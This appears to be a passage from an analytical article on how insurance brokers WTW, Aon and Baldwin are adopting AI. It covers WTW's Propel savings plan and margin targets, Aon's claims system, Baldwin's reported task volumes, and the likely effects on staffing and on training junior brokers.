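FF News reported on 28 April that WTW had appointed Spike Lipkin as its chief AI officer. Lipkin had co-founded Newfront, one of the technology companies that had hoped to outdo the traditional brokers, which WTW had bought. He said AI is "most effective when supplied with a vast amount of proprietary data", which WTW had.

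Lipkin's argument is better than Hess's because it explains why an established broker might use AI more effectively than a newcomer. Hess described what AI did not do at the time, but his own company, WTW, was already getting it to do some of those things. In July he told investors that WTW could send some risks to insurers and arrange binding cover with "minimal manual intervention", according to the transcript in AllMind's *Q2 2026 Willis Towers Watson PLC Earnings Call*. The service had been running for more than a year and covered lines including cyber insurance in North America and international property insurance in Britain.

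WTW's service uses software to place commercial policies, which weakens the claim that commercial insurance always needs people to arrange it. WTW still collects its commission on these policies, so the service doesn't show that clients can do without a broker.

Tracy Dolin-Benguigui of Wolfe Research gave investors a different reason for confidence. She told Divine she expected the soft market to last for some time, and that insurers competing harder for business would need brokers to bring it to them. Lower prices would reduce brokers' commissions but also make insurers less willing to upset brokers.

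### WTW's Propel plan

On 30 July, WTW announced Propel, a plan to use AI and automation throughout the company by the end of 2028. It expects to spend about $625 million in cash and save about $400 million a year once the plan is complete. About $50 million of the annual savings would go into growth, leaving $350 million. At that rate, WTW would recover its spending a little under two years after completion, or sooner if some savings arrive early.

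WTW set out how it expects its adjusted operating margin to change.

| | Effect on margin |
|---|---|
| Margin in 2025 | 25.2% |
| Revenue growing faster than costs, and a more profitable mix of businesses | +2.0 to 2.2 points |
| Savings from Propel | +3.0 to 3.3 points |
| Money put back into growth | About −0.5 points |
| Target for 2028 | About 30% |

Without Propel, the margin would reach only about 27%. The proper starting point for judging the 30% target is WTW's full-year margin of 25.2%. Estrada instead uses the second-quarter margin of 19.5%, which makes the plan look twice as ambitious as it is, because WTW's margin is lower in that quarter than over the full year. Still, the target is higher than the 28.2% that Klauber and colleagues had forecast for 2030.

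Some of the tools are already in use. Newfront's software lets AI agents search several of WTW's older computer systems and carry out tasks in them. Hess said a schedule of insurance, a list of a client's policies, once took four hours to prepare and now takes about five minutes. Dividing a premium among the buildings in a property portfolio used to take two to four weeks and now takes minutes once the final premiums are known.

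The overall target of $400 million looks surprisingly modest beside such examples. It is only about 5.5% of WTW's adjusted costs in 2025, whereas the schedule takes 98% less time to prepare. One reason is that most of the work is not like preparing a schedule. In North America, WTW reduced the time its staff needed for core pension valuations by 7% in 2025, which is probably a better guide for jobs that involve both calculation and judgement.

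Clients may also benefit from the faster work without paying more. WTW says it will offer them quicker service and less paperwork. It has not promised lower fees, and its margin target depends on keeping most of the savings.

### Aon's and Baldwin's programmes

Aon has concentrated on claims. Its Claims Copilot puts much of its claims information from around the world on a single system. Greg Case, the chief executive, said this would give clients the same service everywhere and help Aon's staff negotiate new policies. A broker with such records could, for instance, warn a client before she chose an insurer that often disputes flood damage claims. This would add to the market knowledge that Klauber and colleagues counted among a large broker's advantages. Aon described the system's expansion in its second-quarter results but gave no figure for savings.

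Baldwin's staff completed more than 47,000 tasks with AI in 17 weeks, or roughly 550 each working day, according to *The biggest AI disruption in insurance is the advisor* (Baldwin, 2026), a Fortune essay by the company's chief executive, Trevor Baldwin. He reported quality above 98%, but did not explain what counted as a task or how the company judged quality. If the other 2% contained mistakes, up to 940 tasks would have needed correcting, and some mistakes, such as a wrong policy limit, are much more serious than others, such as a misspelt address.

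In one early test, AI reviewed a claim and within minutes found gaps that led to an extra $71,000 for the client. An employee still had to judge the findings. A busy broker might have missed the gaps, though the example comes from a chief executive, who would naturally pick his best case.

Baldwin said the company was redesigning its work instead of only speeding up each step. Renewing a mid-sized business's insurance takes weeks, most of them spent waiting for the next person to take over, so making each person faster does little to shorten the process. Yet the company's organic growth was 2% in each of the first two quarters, so its programme had not noticeably increased revenue by the summer.

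### What happens to the staff?

WTW has about 48,100 employees. It didn't give a number of job cuts when it announced Propel, but Andrew Krasner, the finance chief, said the plan would "better align our workforce with strategic priorities", which could include cuts. As an illustration, if half of the $400 million came from pay and each job cost $100,000 a year, WTW would need 2,000 fewer people, or about 4% of its staff.

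WTW could get there without dismissing many people. In its pension actuarial work, it already replaces only nine of every ten people who leave, Hess said. If a tenth of the staff left each year, that policy would reduce their number by 1% a year. Klauber and colleagues had predicted this kind of slower hiring instead of large job cuts.

Slower hiring is harder on people looking for a first job than on those already employed. Dolin-Benguigui told Divine that her 18-year-old niece had doubts about becoming an actuary because of AI, and that "actuaries should be afraid for their jobs". But the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of actuaries to grow by 22% between 2024 and 2034. Both could be right for a while if other employers hire more actuaries than companies like WTW do without.

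Trevor Baldwin worries about how beginners will learn. New employees used to review policies, prepare applications to insurers and sit beside experienced colleagues. After reviewing enough ordinary policies, a junior might notice that a furniture maker's flood cover left out the goods in its warehouse. Baldwin expects AI to eliminate the tasks this training depends on. He warned that if brokers do nothing else, they will produce "advisors who can operate the tools but cannot challenge them".

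His company plans to give beginners difficult client problems earlier, and more organised mentoring. Its internal training school will let them test an insurance programme against AI or ask why a senior colleague arranged cover in a certain way. The plan is sensible but unproven, because beginners may learn less when they get an answer in seconds than when they spend an afternoon finding it. Baldwin's essay also doesn't say how many beginners the company is hiring.

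Competition makes the problem harder to solve, because a broker that stopped training juniors could save money now and recruit experienced people from its rivals later. If every broker did this, there would soon be nobody to recruit. Retirements make the problem more urgent. Robinson cites an estimate that 400,000 veteran brokers would reach retirement age by the end of 2026, without naming its source. Even if the true number is much lower, the people best able to check the AI's work are the closest to retiring.
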